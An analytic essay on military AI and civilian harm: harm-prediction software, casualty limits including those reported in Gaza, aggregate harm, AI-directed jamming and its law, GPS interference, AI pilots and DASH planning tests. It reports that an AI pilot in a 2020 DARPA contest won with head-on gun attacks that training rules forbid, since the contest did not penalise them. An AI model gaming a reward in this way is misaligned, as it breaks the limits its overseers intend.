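Armed forces still have reason to use software that predicts harm. Chapa (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* that they have a moral obligation, whenever possible, to improve commanders' predictions of the good and harm an attack will do. Even a commander with good judgment can't weigh the family's lives while wrongly believing that the farmhouse is empty. War on the Rocks goes further and suggests using AI to challenge each targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

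Chapa's argument is convincing for any single strike, provided the estimates are better. But if a program compares 20 combinations of weapon and time and recommends the one with the lowest estimated harm, it will tend to pick combinations whose harm it has underestimated. Analysts should therefore re-estimate the harm from the chosen option using separate data.

Better estimates can lead to more strikes, which can increase both the total harm and the number of wrong targets. If new software cuts the expected deaths per strike from four to two, but more confident commanders approve 500 strikes instead of 200, the expected total deaths rise from 800 to 1,000.

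### Limits set in advance

Zając proposes dividing the work between commanders and machines. Some autonomous weapons would operate only where there are no civilians. Others would attack particular targets for which a commander has already judged how much harm is acceptable. In a conventional war of attrition, commanders could also set a limit on the civilian harm they would accept for destroying each type of equipment. To use invented numbers, they might accept one expected civilian death for a tank and none for a supply truck. The weapon would attack only if its estimate of civilian harm stayed within the limit.

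Setting the limit in advance lets the commander decide calmly and with legal advice, whereas a crew under fire may have only seconds. However, the value of a target changes, as Zając's own example of the tank on the road shows. If the offensive moves to another road, the limit for the tank should fall, but the weapon will apply the old one until somebody updates it.

A limit on expected civilian deaths can serve as a ceiling, which attackers must ask a superior before exceeding, or as a licence, which makes any strike below it acceptable. Only the ceiling is compatible with the legal test, because even one civilian death may be excessive for a target of little value. A limit that a weapon applies on its own is a licence, so it is lawful only if the commander sets it low enough for the least valuable target it covers.

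During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US military required the defence secretary's approval for any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians, a threshold called the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. The New York Times reported that year that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved them all.

The Pentagon dropped the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the cutoff to Defense Daily as a "forcing mechanism" that made officials discuss what was acceptable. The department replied that its estimation process was rigorous enough without one. Holewinski has a point, because a command that sets no number still accepts some level of harm, and outsiders are less likely to find out what that level is.

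### The reported Israeli allowances

The best-known recent limits on civilian deaths come from Gaza. Yuval Abraham's investigation revealed how the Lavender program marked people as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him that the Israeli army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant in the first weeks of the war, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk.

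The army acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of that day, but said its forces had followed the law. In its April 2024 statement on Lavender, the army says that it assesses advantage and expected harm for each strike individually, not by category, and that it doesn't strike if the harm would be excessive. Israeli officials also stress that Hamas operates from homes and other civilian buildings. This can make a strike on such a building lawful, but the residents still count in the calculation, since both US and French doctrine include people whom the enemy uses as shields against their will.

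If the figure of 20 only determined which officer could approve a strike, it was a ceiling like the American one, and the army's account could be accurate. If officers treated it as permission, it replaced the judgment about each strike that the law requires. A general allowance of 20 deaths for a junior militant is very hard to justify, because killing one usually brings little military advantage. A count of how often officers rejected strikes below the limit as excessive would help show how they used the figure, but the army has not published one.

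A limit per target does not cap total civilian deaths either. Lavender reportedly marked up to 37,000 people. If the army had used the full allowance of 15 civilians for each, it would have killed 555,000, about a quarter of Gaza's population. No source suggests that anyone intended this, and many strikes would have killed far fewer civilians than the limit allowed, but the limit would not have ruled it out. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) uses the AI systems deployed in Gaza to illustrate gaps in the law, including the law on proportionality. The treatment of accumulated harm is arguably the largest of these gaps.

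### Five hundred acceptable strikes

Suppose a force carries out 500 strikes in a week. Each is expected to kill two civilians, and for each an officer reasonably judges that destroying one rocket launcher is worth that harm. Together the strikes are expected to kill 1,000 civilians, but no officer has judged whether the week's gains are worth that total.

Headquarters can predict the total number of deaths much more easily than its officers can predict the result of any one strike. If the deaths per strike have a standard deviation of three, a single strike may kill nobody or a whole family. Over 500 independent strikes, the standard deviation of the total is only about 67, so the total will probably lie between 870 and 1,130.

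Even if every individual judgment is right, the total needs a separate judgment unless each officer knows about all the other strikes. Suppose the enemy has 500 launchers but crews for only 300, and can't train more. Once the force has destroyed 200 launchers, every remaining crew still has one, so those strikes have achieved little beyond allowing later ones to reduce the enemy's fire. If the force has time for only 200 strikes, it may kill 400 civilians without reducing the enemy's fire at all. On each officer's screen, these strikes look as valuable as any others.

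The law is unsettled on whether proportionality should be judged strike by strike or across a campaign. The rule applies to "an attack", which suggests judging each strike separately. But in *Kupreškić* (2000), the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that repeated attacks of doubtful legality might together be unlawful even if none clearly was on its own. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing replied that a series of lawful attacks doesn't become a crime merely because there are many of them. It interpreted the judgment as calling for an overall assessment of civilian victims against the goals of the campaign. It then looked at the campaign's total, about 495 civilians killed, and recommended no investigation.

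Britain, Germany and several other states declared when they joined Additional Protocol I that they assess the military advantage from an attack as a whole, not from its isolated parts. Adding up the advantage this way but not the harm would be inconsistent. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians in "military operations", a broader term than attacks. The declarations and Article 57 support a duty to track total civilian harm, though they set no limit on it.

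Ethically, a government that would refuse to accept 1,000 deaths for an aim shouldn't be able to avoid that decision by dividing it among 500 officers. The commander of the whole operation is best placed to judge the total in military terms, because that person sees all the strikes and can tell when further ones add little. Ministers set the aim, so they should judge whether it is worth the expected deaths. Both need a running forecast of total harm, which the targeting software could produce by adding up its existing estimates.

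According to The New York Times, an Israeli order of 8 October 2023 allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and the command removed this limit two days later. Military officials described it as a cap on the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt told the newspaper that officers might have understood it as a quota to fill. A forecast that triggers a review of the campaign would carry less of this risk than a daily allowance.

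### When every estimate contains the same mistake

The range of 870 to 1,130 deaths assumes that the estimates are right on average. If many analysts work separately, some will guess too high and others too low, so their errors will partly cancel out. If one model produces every estimate, a mistake in it skews the estimates for all 500 strikes in the same direction.

Abraham's sources described a mistake of this kind. To estimate how many people were in a house, the Israeli army's software reportedly took the number who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. If half were thought to have left, the software would estimate that a house with ten residents held five people. The army says it uses various methods to estimate harm.

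If only a quarter of the residents had left, such a house would hold 7.5 people on average, and every estimate would be a third too low. In the example of 500 strikes, the true expectation would be three deaths per strike and 1,500 in total. With a ceiling of two expected deaths per strike, all 500 should have gone to a superior, but none would have. A reviewer who carefully checked each strike against the displayed estimate would not find the error.

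A force can detect such an error by comparing its estimates with what happened. After 50 strikes, the model in this example would have predicted 100 deaths, while a full count would find about 150. If the model were right, a count that high would occur only about 1% of the time. The force could then correct the model before the other 450 strikes.

This requires someone to count the dead, and armed forces often do it badly. For an investigation published in 2017, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Drone video rarely shows people buried under a collapsed house, so a model corrected only with such video could appear accurate while still underestimating deaths.

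## Electronic warfare: control and civilian harm when AI directs jamming

Armed forces developed their methods for estimating civilian harm with bombs and shells in mind. Jamming can also harm civilians, but it causes no blast damage, and the force responsible may never learn of the harm.

Electronic attack is the part of electronic warfare that jams or deceives radars, radios and navigation. Its two main airborne forms are support jamming, which protects other aircraft, usually from a distance, and self-protection jamming, which defends the aircraft carrying the jammer. Neither normally damages the receiver. The jammer drowns out a signal with noise or sends back an altered copy, so a radar's screen shows nothing useful or an aircraft in the wrong place.

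### From radio pulses to a response

An aircraft near a front line may receive thousands of radar pulses a second from dozens of emitters, mixed together. Its software groups pulses that come from the same direction and have a similar frequency, length and spacing, since they probably belong to the same radar. If a group matches a radar type in the software's library, the software looks up a response that works against that type.

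If a signal matches no known type, older software can only display it as unknown or show the nearest known type. A learned model can estimate what the new emitter is doing, such as searching the sky or guiding a missile, from features it shares with radars in the training data. The system then selects a countermeasure, transmits it and checks whether the signal changes. This feedback is poor because the aircraft's sensors can't show what the radar's operators see, so a radar whose signal stays the same may be either blinded or unaffected.

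For much of the 20th century, a radar's library entry stayed useful for years. Operators can now reprogram most of the important Russian and Chinese ground and naval radars over a USB connection, according to *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO* (Bronk, 2025). In early 2022, American F-35s on NATO's eastern border received signals from a Russian S-300 air-defence system and did not always recognise it, apparently because it was using a wartime mode that NATO had never recorded. Other intelligence had already located the battery, so the pilots were in no danger and analysts could match the new signal to a known radar.

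An aircraft with a fixed library can't use a newly recorded signal until staff on the ground have processed it. Analysts have to find the signal among terabytes of recordings, match it to a particular radar and enter it in a database. Other specialists then prepare new files for each type of aircraft. AI can greatly shorten this work. Bronk reports that fairly simple AI tools let the Royal Air Force analyse large datasets from one of its aircraft more than 200 times as fast. A human analyst still confirms what the signal is before any aircraft uses the new entry.

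"Cognitive" electronic warfare moves the whole process on board. The software identifies an unfamiliar signal and generates a response during the flight, at or close to real time, which removes both the delay and the analyst's check. Bronk thinks that such systems still face major technical and organisational obstacles before air forces can certify them and use them widely. One obstacle is the danger to their own side, because allied aircraft won't have a newly generated jamming signal in their libraries and will register it as unknown and possibly hostile.

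### What people can decide beforehand

A person can often approve the jamming of a particular emitter, but not each response to a radar that changes frequency with every pulse. A commander can decide before take-off whether to jam a radar that was mapped the day before. If the crew discovers a radar only when it starts guiding a missile towards them, they may have 30 seconds for everything, including evasive turns. Support jamming therefore usually leaves more time for a human decision than self-protection jamming does, and the two need different approval rules.

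The table shows the main limits and safeguards that people can set in advance. The examples are illustrations, not any force's actual settings.

| Setting | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Never jam distress or air-traffic channels | Civilians may share a permitted band |
| Area | Respond only to emitters north of the river | The jamming signal carries on past the target |
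| Power | Use the least that works, up to a ceiling | A civilian receiver may be much closer than the target |
| Permitted responses | Jam a tracking radar for up to 30 seconds | The software may mistake a civilian radar for a tracking radar |
| Stop command | The pilot or a controller can switch the jammer off | The command may arrive too late or not at all |
| Recordings | Store the signal, label, score, response, time, position and software version | They help only afterwards, and only if somebody reviews them |

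The area that jamming affects is especially hard to limit. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a civilian receiver 5 km from the jammer and in the same direction as a radar 50 km away receives 100 times as much power as the radar does. The planner's map should therefore show where the signal could disturb receivers, as well as which emitters the system may respond to.

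A stop command needs a working link, which the enemy may be jamming. An uncrewed aircraft's permission to jam should therefore expire after a few minutes unless someone renews it. However, the jammer may then switch off while the aircraft behind it still need protection. A commander who judges this too dangerous can allow a longer period, but should set tighter limits on frequency and power.

### The German Eurofighter EK and a planned jamming drone

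Germany's Eurofighter EK (for "electronic combat") will combine software of this kind with missiles. According to FliegerWeb's *Eurofighter EK Electronic Combat*, the German parliament's budget committee approved converting 15 aircraft. The Swedish company Saab supplies self-protection jammers and equipment that locates emitters. The aircraft will carry the American AARGM, a missile that homes in on radars. NATO certification is due by 2030, after which the EK is to replace the Tornado ECR, an older aircraft that hunts air defences.

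Chomsky reports in *Helsing secures major contract to deliver AI for Eurofighter’s next-generation EW capabilities* that the German company Helsing has signed a contract with Saab's German subsidiary to add its Cirra software to Saab's Arexis sensor suite over three years. The contract is worth at least €100 million. The order and the contract are well established, but the account of Cirra's performance comes from the companies. They claim that it uses deep learning to classify unknown air-defence emitters on board and to interpret their "intentions" in real time. Helsing has flown the software on its own test aircraft but hasn't published error rates.

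"Intentions" seems the wrong word for what software can infer from a radar signal. It may be able to infer that the radar has switched from searching to tracking the aircraft, but it cannot tell from the signal alone whether the crew plans to fire or is only trying to identify what it sees. To judge Cirra, an outsider would need to know how often it recognises radar modes that engineers withheld from its training data, and how often it labels civilian radars as threats.

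A wrong label matters much more when it guides a missile than when it triggers a jammer. If the EK briefly jams a radar by mistake, the radar should work again once the jamming stops. If the pilot fires an AARGM at the same signal, people at the radar may die. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 fired an earlier missile of this kind at a US Patriot battery. The battery's radar had locked onto the jet, so the pilot had good reason to feel threatened. The missile damaged the radar but injured nobody.

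Locating an emitter also puts people who have nothing to do with air defence at risk. FFI's *Electromagnetic warfare on the current and future battlefield*, a Norwegian defence research report, notes that transmissions from sensors and radios can reveal a unit's position and expose it to attack. But an accurate position doesn't prove that the transmitter is military. Public accounts don't make clear whether Cirra's labels will help select missile targets. FliegerWeb describes an AI tool that chooses self-protection measures, while the companies say the combined system will help the Eurofighter neutralise air defences. If the pilot choosing a missile target will see these labels, Cirra needs the stricter tests that decision requires.

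Helsing also plans an uncrewed jamming aircraft, the CA-1EA, which it unveiled in Berlin in June 2026. It would jam ground radars and open a corridor for the aircraft behind it (Taylor, 2026, *Electronic attack drone unveiled by Helsing*). The CA-1EA would use the same airframe and autonomy software as a strike version. Stephanie Lingemann, Helsing's head of air systems, said in Aviation Week's *Helsing Targets Electronic Attack Europa CCA For 2031* (2026) that its jammer could work against air defences up to 100 km away and would leave room for 250 kg of short-range missiles. Four drones would fly ahead of two crewed fighters such as Eurofighters.

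These are plans for an aircraft that has not yet flown. When Helsing announced it, the first strike version was being built and test flights were due to start in March 2027. The jammer was to fly in 2028 and be ready for service in 2031. The German air force has expressed interest in an escort jammer, but neither report mentions an order.

Because the CA-1EA carries missiles as well as jammers, it needs a different kind of control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes unarmed platforms, but an American aircraft armed this way would not be exempt. The same label for a signal could lead to jamming or to a missile launch, and nobody on board could recheck a doubtful signal first. The designers should therefore require separate permission for jamming and for launching missiles.

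### Whether jamming is an attack in law

An operation that militaries call an "electronic attack" is an "attack" in law only if it meets the definition in Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, which covers "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Proportionality and most duties of precaution apply only to attacks. Forces must still direct other military operations only at military objectives (Article 48) and take constant care to spare civilians (Article 57(1)).

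On the narrow view, an operation is an attack only if it is likely to cause death, injury or physical damage. Israel's official position, published on the UN-run Cyber Policy Portal, is that "certain types of electronic warfare" have therefore never counted as attacks. A loss of function isn't enough unless it is likely to lead to physical damage. For example, cutting the power at a military airfield may be an attack if an aircraft is likely to crash as a result.

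Graff and Yde take a similar view in *Elektronisk krigsførelse i folkeretligt perspektiv*, a background paper for the Danish defence ministry, though they don't speak for the government. They conclude that most jamming is not an attack because its effects are temporary, and that equipment with only such effects is not a weapon and needs no legal review. That is reasonable for a simple jammer, but it would be a poor reason to skip legal review of software that also helps choose what a missile hits.

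On the wider view, disabling an object can count as an attack. The ICRC holds this view, and Germany has stated that an operation can be an attack without causing physical damage comparable to that of conventional weapons. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) found 24 states that mention the notion of attack in their published positions. Twelve lean towards the wider view, six lean towards the narrow one, and six leave the question open.

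These positions concern cyber operations, so they apply to jamming only by analogy. A jammed radio usually recovers by itself, whereas malware may leave a computer useless until someone repairs it. France does not require physical damage for an operation to count as an attack, but its 2019 position counts a temporary loss of function only if the adversary has to act to restore the system, for instance by reinstalling it. On that test, much ordinary jamming would not be an attack.

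The best argument for the wider view is that patients suffer the same way whether a bomb or a radio signal cuts off their hospital. Its opponents can reply that commanders would have to assess jamming a soldier's radio as if it were an air strike, which might make jamming less attractive than bombing. But Rodenhäuser (2025), an ICRC legal adviser, argues in *International humanitarian law and connectivity disruptions during armed conflict* that the rule of precautions sometimes requires forces to disrupt communications electronically instead of destroying the equipment, because this does less harm to civilians.

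Under either view, a force may jam an air-defence radar because it is a military objective, but the views differ over side effects. If the jamming also disables a weather radar at a civilian airfield, then under the wider view the commander may have to weigh that loss in the proportionality assessment. Under the narrow view, the commander has only a duty of constant care unless physical harm is foreseeable.

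A hospital's radio link has special protection. Rodenhäuser concludes that forces must not direct disruptions at communications dedicated to medical missions, whether or not the disruption is an attack. The law is harder to apply when a force jams enemy radios and also blocks an ambulance service on the same frequencies. If the commander knows that wounded people will probably die without ambulances, the jamming is an attack even on the narrow view, which requires foreseeable physical harm. If the jamming only prevents relatives from exchanging news, whether it is an attack remains disputed.

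Rodenhäuser would consider how long a disruption lasts, which services it affects, how far it reaches and what it does to civilian life. A planner can turn most of these factors into settings, such as a time limit or a protected frequency. Intention matters too. Graff and Yde compare a jamming bubble that protects a patrol from remotely detonated bombs with the jamming of all civilian phones in an area so that nobody can warn the enemy. They consider the second more problematic because it is aimed at civilians' communications.

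Incoming drones and passing airliners both use satellite navigation. A headquarters that jams it to divert drones may send one into an apartment building. Maxime Nijs, a researcher at Ghent University, discusses this case in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026). He accepts that jamming radio and television broadcasts has traditionally not counted as an attack, but argues that jamming the drones does, because the defender can foresee that some will crash and may hurt people. In his work on cyber operations, the legal scholar William Boothby argues instead that someone who merely parries an enemy weapon, without choosing where it lands, does not carry out an attack.

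Nijs has the better argument. A gunner who shoots down a drone doesn't choose where the wreckage falls either, but the law still treats the shot as an attack because Article 49 covers defence. On his view, the headquarters may still defend itself, but the commander must ask whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive and whether guns or another feasible defence would cause less.

### What navigation jamming does to airliners

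How the airliners count in that assessment depends on how much danger they are in. On 9 November 2026, around 140 flights lost GPS for about 20 minutes over the North Sea, eastern England and the Netherlands, according to LBC's *Russian warship suspected of jamming GPS on 140 flights off UK coast*. An analysis placed the likely source about 190 miles off the English coast, where a Russian warship was escorting three cargo vessels. The analysts could neither confirm nor rule out that the convoy was the source.

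A signal from one place at sea could plausibly have such a wide effect. The curve of the earth blocks a ship's signal from most people on land, but an airliner at 10 km has a direct line of sight to a ship about 400 km away. According to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026), seven aircraft bound for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport reported problems and landed safely. Dutch air traffic control considers jamming the likely cause and saw no risk to safety.

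Interference is far more common further east. Jamming and spoofing (sending false navigation signals) disrupted nearly 123,000 flights over the Baltic region and Poland between January and April 2025, according to a report by Sweden and five neighbouring countries that GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* describes. In April, they affected more than 27 per cent of the region's flights. According to industry data reported by RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, there were more than 430,000 incidents worldwide in 2024. The airline association IATA found a 193 per cent increase from 2023 to 2025 across regions including Eastern Europe and the Middle East. But Latvia saw a tentative improvement in May 2026, although interference remained well above normal, according to BB.lv's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026).

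These figures count different things, so they can't be added together. Pilots reported only 2.6 to 8.1 per cent of the interference that sensors detected, according to monthly figures up to May 2026 that ICAO (2026), the UN's aviation agency, presented at a workshop. On those figures, the true number of events would be 12 to 38 times the reported number. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) cites a higher estimate of 50 times for spoofing.

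Most flights that lose satellite navigation continue safely on other systems, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, confirms that aircraft can operate safely without it. But the loss leaves crews with fewer ways to notice another fault. Of about 6,000 spoofing incidents EASA recorded in 2025, a quarter happened during the approach to landing, when there is little time to sort out conflicting instruments. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a guide from the air traffic control industry, describes an aircraft that left its assigned altitude in one such event.

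The effects of spoofing can also outlast the signal. ICAO's workshop material covers 397 transatlantic flights that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About three-quarters transmitted reliable position data again as soon as they left the affected area, but roughly one in ten were still transmitting positions without assured accuracy when they reached the ocean. A command to stop spoofing would not have helped those crews. This is a good reason to treat false navigation signals more strictly than plain jamming, and it weakens the assumption that electronic effects are always temporary.

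The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backup navigation systems, says GPS interference has already caused deaths, but this is difficult to prove. In December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet lost GPS on its way to Grozny in Russia, came under Russian air-defence fire and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. The missile damage brought it down, so the jamming was at most a contributing factor.

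Democracies jam satellite navigation too. Israel's military confirmed in April 2024 that it was disrupting GPS to counter incoming weapons. There is no evidence in the published figures that AI directed the jammers, and adding it could either reduce or increase the disruption to flights. Software that switches on a jammer only when a drone approaches would disrupt fewer flights than a jammer that runs all day. But if automation makes jammers cheap enough to install at every base, the total number of disrupted flights could still rise.

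### An unknown signal near an airport

Suppose that, during a war, a Eurofighter EK escorting other aircraft receives a signal from a hill 15 km from a civilian airport. The signal matches nothing in the aircraft's library. The software gives a score of 0.70 for a new air-defence radar and 0.30 for a new air-traffic radar. Assume tests have shown that these scores are calibrated for this region.

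An unknown signal is a sensible reason to warn the pilot, but not enough to justify firing. Bronk explains that a force that knows all its own and its allies' signals can in theory presume that an unknown one belongs to the enemy. This reasoning is common, but a complete list of friendly military signals does not include every civilian radar, and cognitive jammers would make even the friendly list incomplete.

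How certain the crew should be depends on how much harm each mistake would cause. Let *E* be the harm from acting against a civilian radar and *A* the harm from failing to act against a hostile one. If *p* is the chance that the radar is hostile, acting causes less expected harm than holding back when *p* is greater than *E* / (*E* + *A*).

Brief self-protection jamming might blind the airport's radar for half a minute, whereas failing to jam a hostile radar could get the crew killed. If the first mistake is a tenth as bad as the second, jamming is justified when the probability that the radar is hostile exceeds about 9 per cent. A missile fired by mistake would probably kill the radar's staff, while the aircraft could often jam or turn away instead. If a wrong launch is nine times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the threshold for firing is 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, the EK should jam if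 necessary but not fire.

The ratios here are invented, and people must choose the real ones. Reaching 90 per cent would not by itself make the strike lawful, because the crew must still verify the target as far as feasible and consider proportionality. But the calculation shows why using one confidence threshold for both the jammer and the missile would be a mistake.

The software may therefore act on its own to warn the crew, record the signal and estimate the emitter's position. If the signal stays fixed on the aircraft as a tracking radar's would, the software may also jam it in a narrow beam, at limited power, for up to 30 seconds. It may not interfere with satellite navigation or distress frequencies, or present the emitter to the pilot as a confirmed missile target. The display should keep showing "unknown, possibly civilian" until better evidence arrives.

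A person should decide whether to use support jamming for the 15 minutes that the other aircraft need to pass, because an airliner may be landing. The pilot or a controller can ask whether the airport is open, whether the signal sweeps at the steady rate typical of air-traffic radar, and whether other intelligence shows a military unit on the hill. If the answers don't come in time, the aircraft may have to take another route.

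The commander who approves these settings for the mission is accountable for them, including any left at the supplier's default. To choose them properly, the commander needs to know how often the software mistakes civilian radars for military ones. Specialists who know of such a weakness and don't report it are accountable for that omission. The pilot is accountable for launching a missile, and for leaving the jammer on after learning that the signal is probably the airport's. If the jammer did jam the airport's radar, reviewers can use the recording to check whether the software exceeded its limits. If it stayed within them, the commander has to justify the limits and change them before the next flight.

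## Combat-air command: delegating to AI pilots and planning software

A commander who approves a jammer's settings before take-off leaves part of the work to software and stays accountable for the result. Armed forces have long delegated work to people in much the same way. A superior sets the aim and the limits, a subordinate chooses the means, and the superior remains accountable for the outcome. An air commander might order four jets to keep enemy fighters away from a tanker aircraft until noon without crossing a border. The leader of the four then decides where to patrol, when to switch on the radar and which jet takes on which opponent.

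Air forces now want to leave such choices to software. An AI pilot flies and fights in one aircraft, while planning software proposes courses of action to the staff who direct many.

### What a commander can delegate to software

An order to protect a tanker aircraft omits things a flight leader already understands, such as that the patrol is pointless if the tanker goes home early and that a missile shouldn't pass close to an airliner. Software applies only the limits that people have written down or trained into it. In 2020, an AI pilot from the American company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It scored many of its hits in head-on gun attacks at very short range, which US Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. The contest did not penalise such attacks, so the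 software had not been trained to avoid them.

Human pilots also misread orders, but a pilot who is unsure can ask what the commander meant. Software requests clarification only in situations that its designers have marked as doubtful. An ambiguous order will also probably cause the same error in every aircraft that runs the same software, although one correction can then fix them all.

The threat of a court martial makes pilots careful because they care about their freedom and their careers. Software can't be deterred by punishment, but a commander can reduce the risk of harm by testing, restricting or grounding it, much as a squadron commander stops an unreliable pilot from flying. Grounding the software does nothing, however, for victims who want someone punished.

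A human subordinate must refuse a clearly unlawful order, but software will block one only if someone has built in a limit that covers the case. A commander who delegates to software therefore loses a second person's judgment, as well as someone who would share the blame. Delegation can still be sound, but the commander must spell out limits that a trained officer would infer, and must know what the software does when an order no longer fits the situation.

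### AI pilots in the air and in the simulator

Centaur is an AI pilot from Helsing, the German company whose software will also go into the Eurofighter EK. In May and June 2025, it flew three times in a Gripen E, a Saab fighter. According to Saab, Centaur carried out the manoeuvres in practice combat beyond visual range, where pilots fight with radar and long-range missiles, and cued the pilot to fire. The opponent on the last flight was a real Gripen D. A human pilot sat in the cockpit throughout and could take over at any time.

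Helsing has since shown Centaur in simulated fights. Rhein-Zeitung's *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten* reports that a former German military pilot and a former Mexican air force pilot lost to it several times at a demonstration for Germany's digital minister in September 2026. This is some evidence that Centaur can outfly experienced pilots in Helsing's own simulator. Its relevance to real combat depends on the starting positions, the number of fights and, above all, the information Centaur received. In the 2020 contest, the software received its opponent's exact position at every moment, which no radar provides.

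Robert Fink, a technology chief at Helsing, says that Centaur's training no longer depends on recordings of real terrain, weather and enemy aircraft. Users enter the terrain, time of day and visibility they want, and generative AI creates the surroundings, so the AI pilot can complete decades of training in minutes or hours. The speed is useful, but a mistake in the simulation will affect all of that training. If simulated radars never lose a target in a tight turn, the AI pilot may learn tactics that fail with real radars.

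Centaur is also meant to fly the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed jet that Helsing unveiled in 2025 (Taylor, 2025, *Autonomous fighter jet design CA-1 Europa unveiled by Helsing*). *Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1* (2026) describes the jet's missions as air-to-ground. Telling military vehicles from civilian ones is the hard part of such missions, and victories over other aircraft don't show that Centaur can do it.

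The US Air Force calls its uncrewed fighters Collaborative Combat Aircraft. It wants at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026). In July 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A launched an inert air-to-air missile at a target that existed only as data. Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article on an investors' website, says that Anduril's software received the target data before a person authorised the shot, and that the Air Force confirmed only a human operator may ever authorise a release. In November, General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile from an internal bay, also at a digital target (Stassis, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, 2026). Tests against digital targets can show that the chain from authorisation to launch works, but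 not whether the aircraft would distinguish an enemy jet from an airliner.

An American test in October 2026 came closer to delegation. An F-22 fighter pilot gave a single YFQ-44A broad tactical orders, and the YFQ-44A's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to Executive Gov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

In December 2025, Australia's Boeing-built MQ-28A Ghost Bat launched a missile at a target drone while a crewed F/A-18F supplied the targeting data and an E-7A radar aircraft provided command and control, according to Defense News' *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (2026). FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports that the shot took four human commands. That count shows how little work the operators had to do, but not how much control they had, because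 one command to launch matters more than fifty changes of course.

In a later test in California, a Ghost Bat flew to the target area, picked its approach and reached the best point to release a bomb while avoiding air defences. New Atlas' *Boeing’s Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California* reports that it could not drop the bomb until its operator authorised the release. UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drops bomb in US for first time* adds that the defences were simulated, the operator sat at a ground station, and Boeing didn't say whether the bomb hit its target.

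The table shows who decides what in these tests and in the planning experiments described below. The entries on sensors and formation are partly inferred from how the systems work.

| Decision | Centaur on the Gripen E | US and Australian uncrewed aircraft | Planning software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Software flies; the pilot can take over | A person sets the task; software picks the path | Software proposes; staff accept or change it |
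| Formation | None, as it flew alone | A person orders it; software keeps the spacing | Software proposes which aircraft go together |
| Sensor use | Software uses the jet's own sensor data | Mostly software, with data from other aircraft | Software proposes which sensors support the mission |
| Target assignment | The test plan fixed the opponent | People supplied the target | Software matches weapons to targets that people have identified |
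| Weapon release | The pilot, on the software's cue | A person authorises; software may pick the moment | A person, through the normal chain of command |

In the row on weapon release, "authorise" can mean either that a person chooses a target and then permits the shot, or that a person permits a shot at something the software has found. In the tests, people supplied the target, so the aircraft were semi-autonomous as the Pentagon's directive defines the term. If the software later proposes its own targets, the pilot will face the same problem as an officer with a ranked target list, while also flying a jet.

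### Planning software and the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning software in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). For DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build programs that match a known target with an aircraft and a weapon. In DASH 3, that September, American, British and Canadian personnel and the software had to produce whole courses of action. The problems included protecting a disabled navy ship that was adrift and redirecting aircraft after damage to their base.

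| Measure | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time needed by software | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Number of options | 3 from people, 10 from software | More from the software than from people |
| Share of usable options | Software about equal to people; 70% in one case | 48% from people, 97% from the best program |

The DASH 2 times and option counts come from Major General Robert Claude, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Other official accounts also describe the software as much faster, but their figures differ. Claude's times make the software 120 times as fast, while *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, as describing "16-fold faster" recommendations. Claude counted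 about three times as many options from the software, but *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports 30 times as many. The U.S. Department of War says that two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. The figures probably describe different programs or stages of the work.

The quality figures call for more caution because DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account of DASH 3, compares the best of several programs with the human participants in general. The best human team might also have scored well above 48 per cent.

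Ohlund himself gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people often forgot under pressure. The company with the best program had first converted all this background into a form its software could use. That advantage is fair if staffs can prepare data as carefully in a war, but new reports will then arrive faster than anyone can process them.

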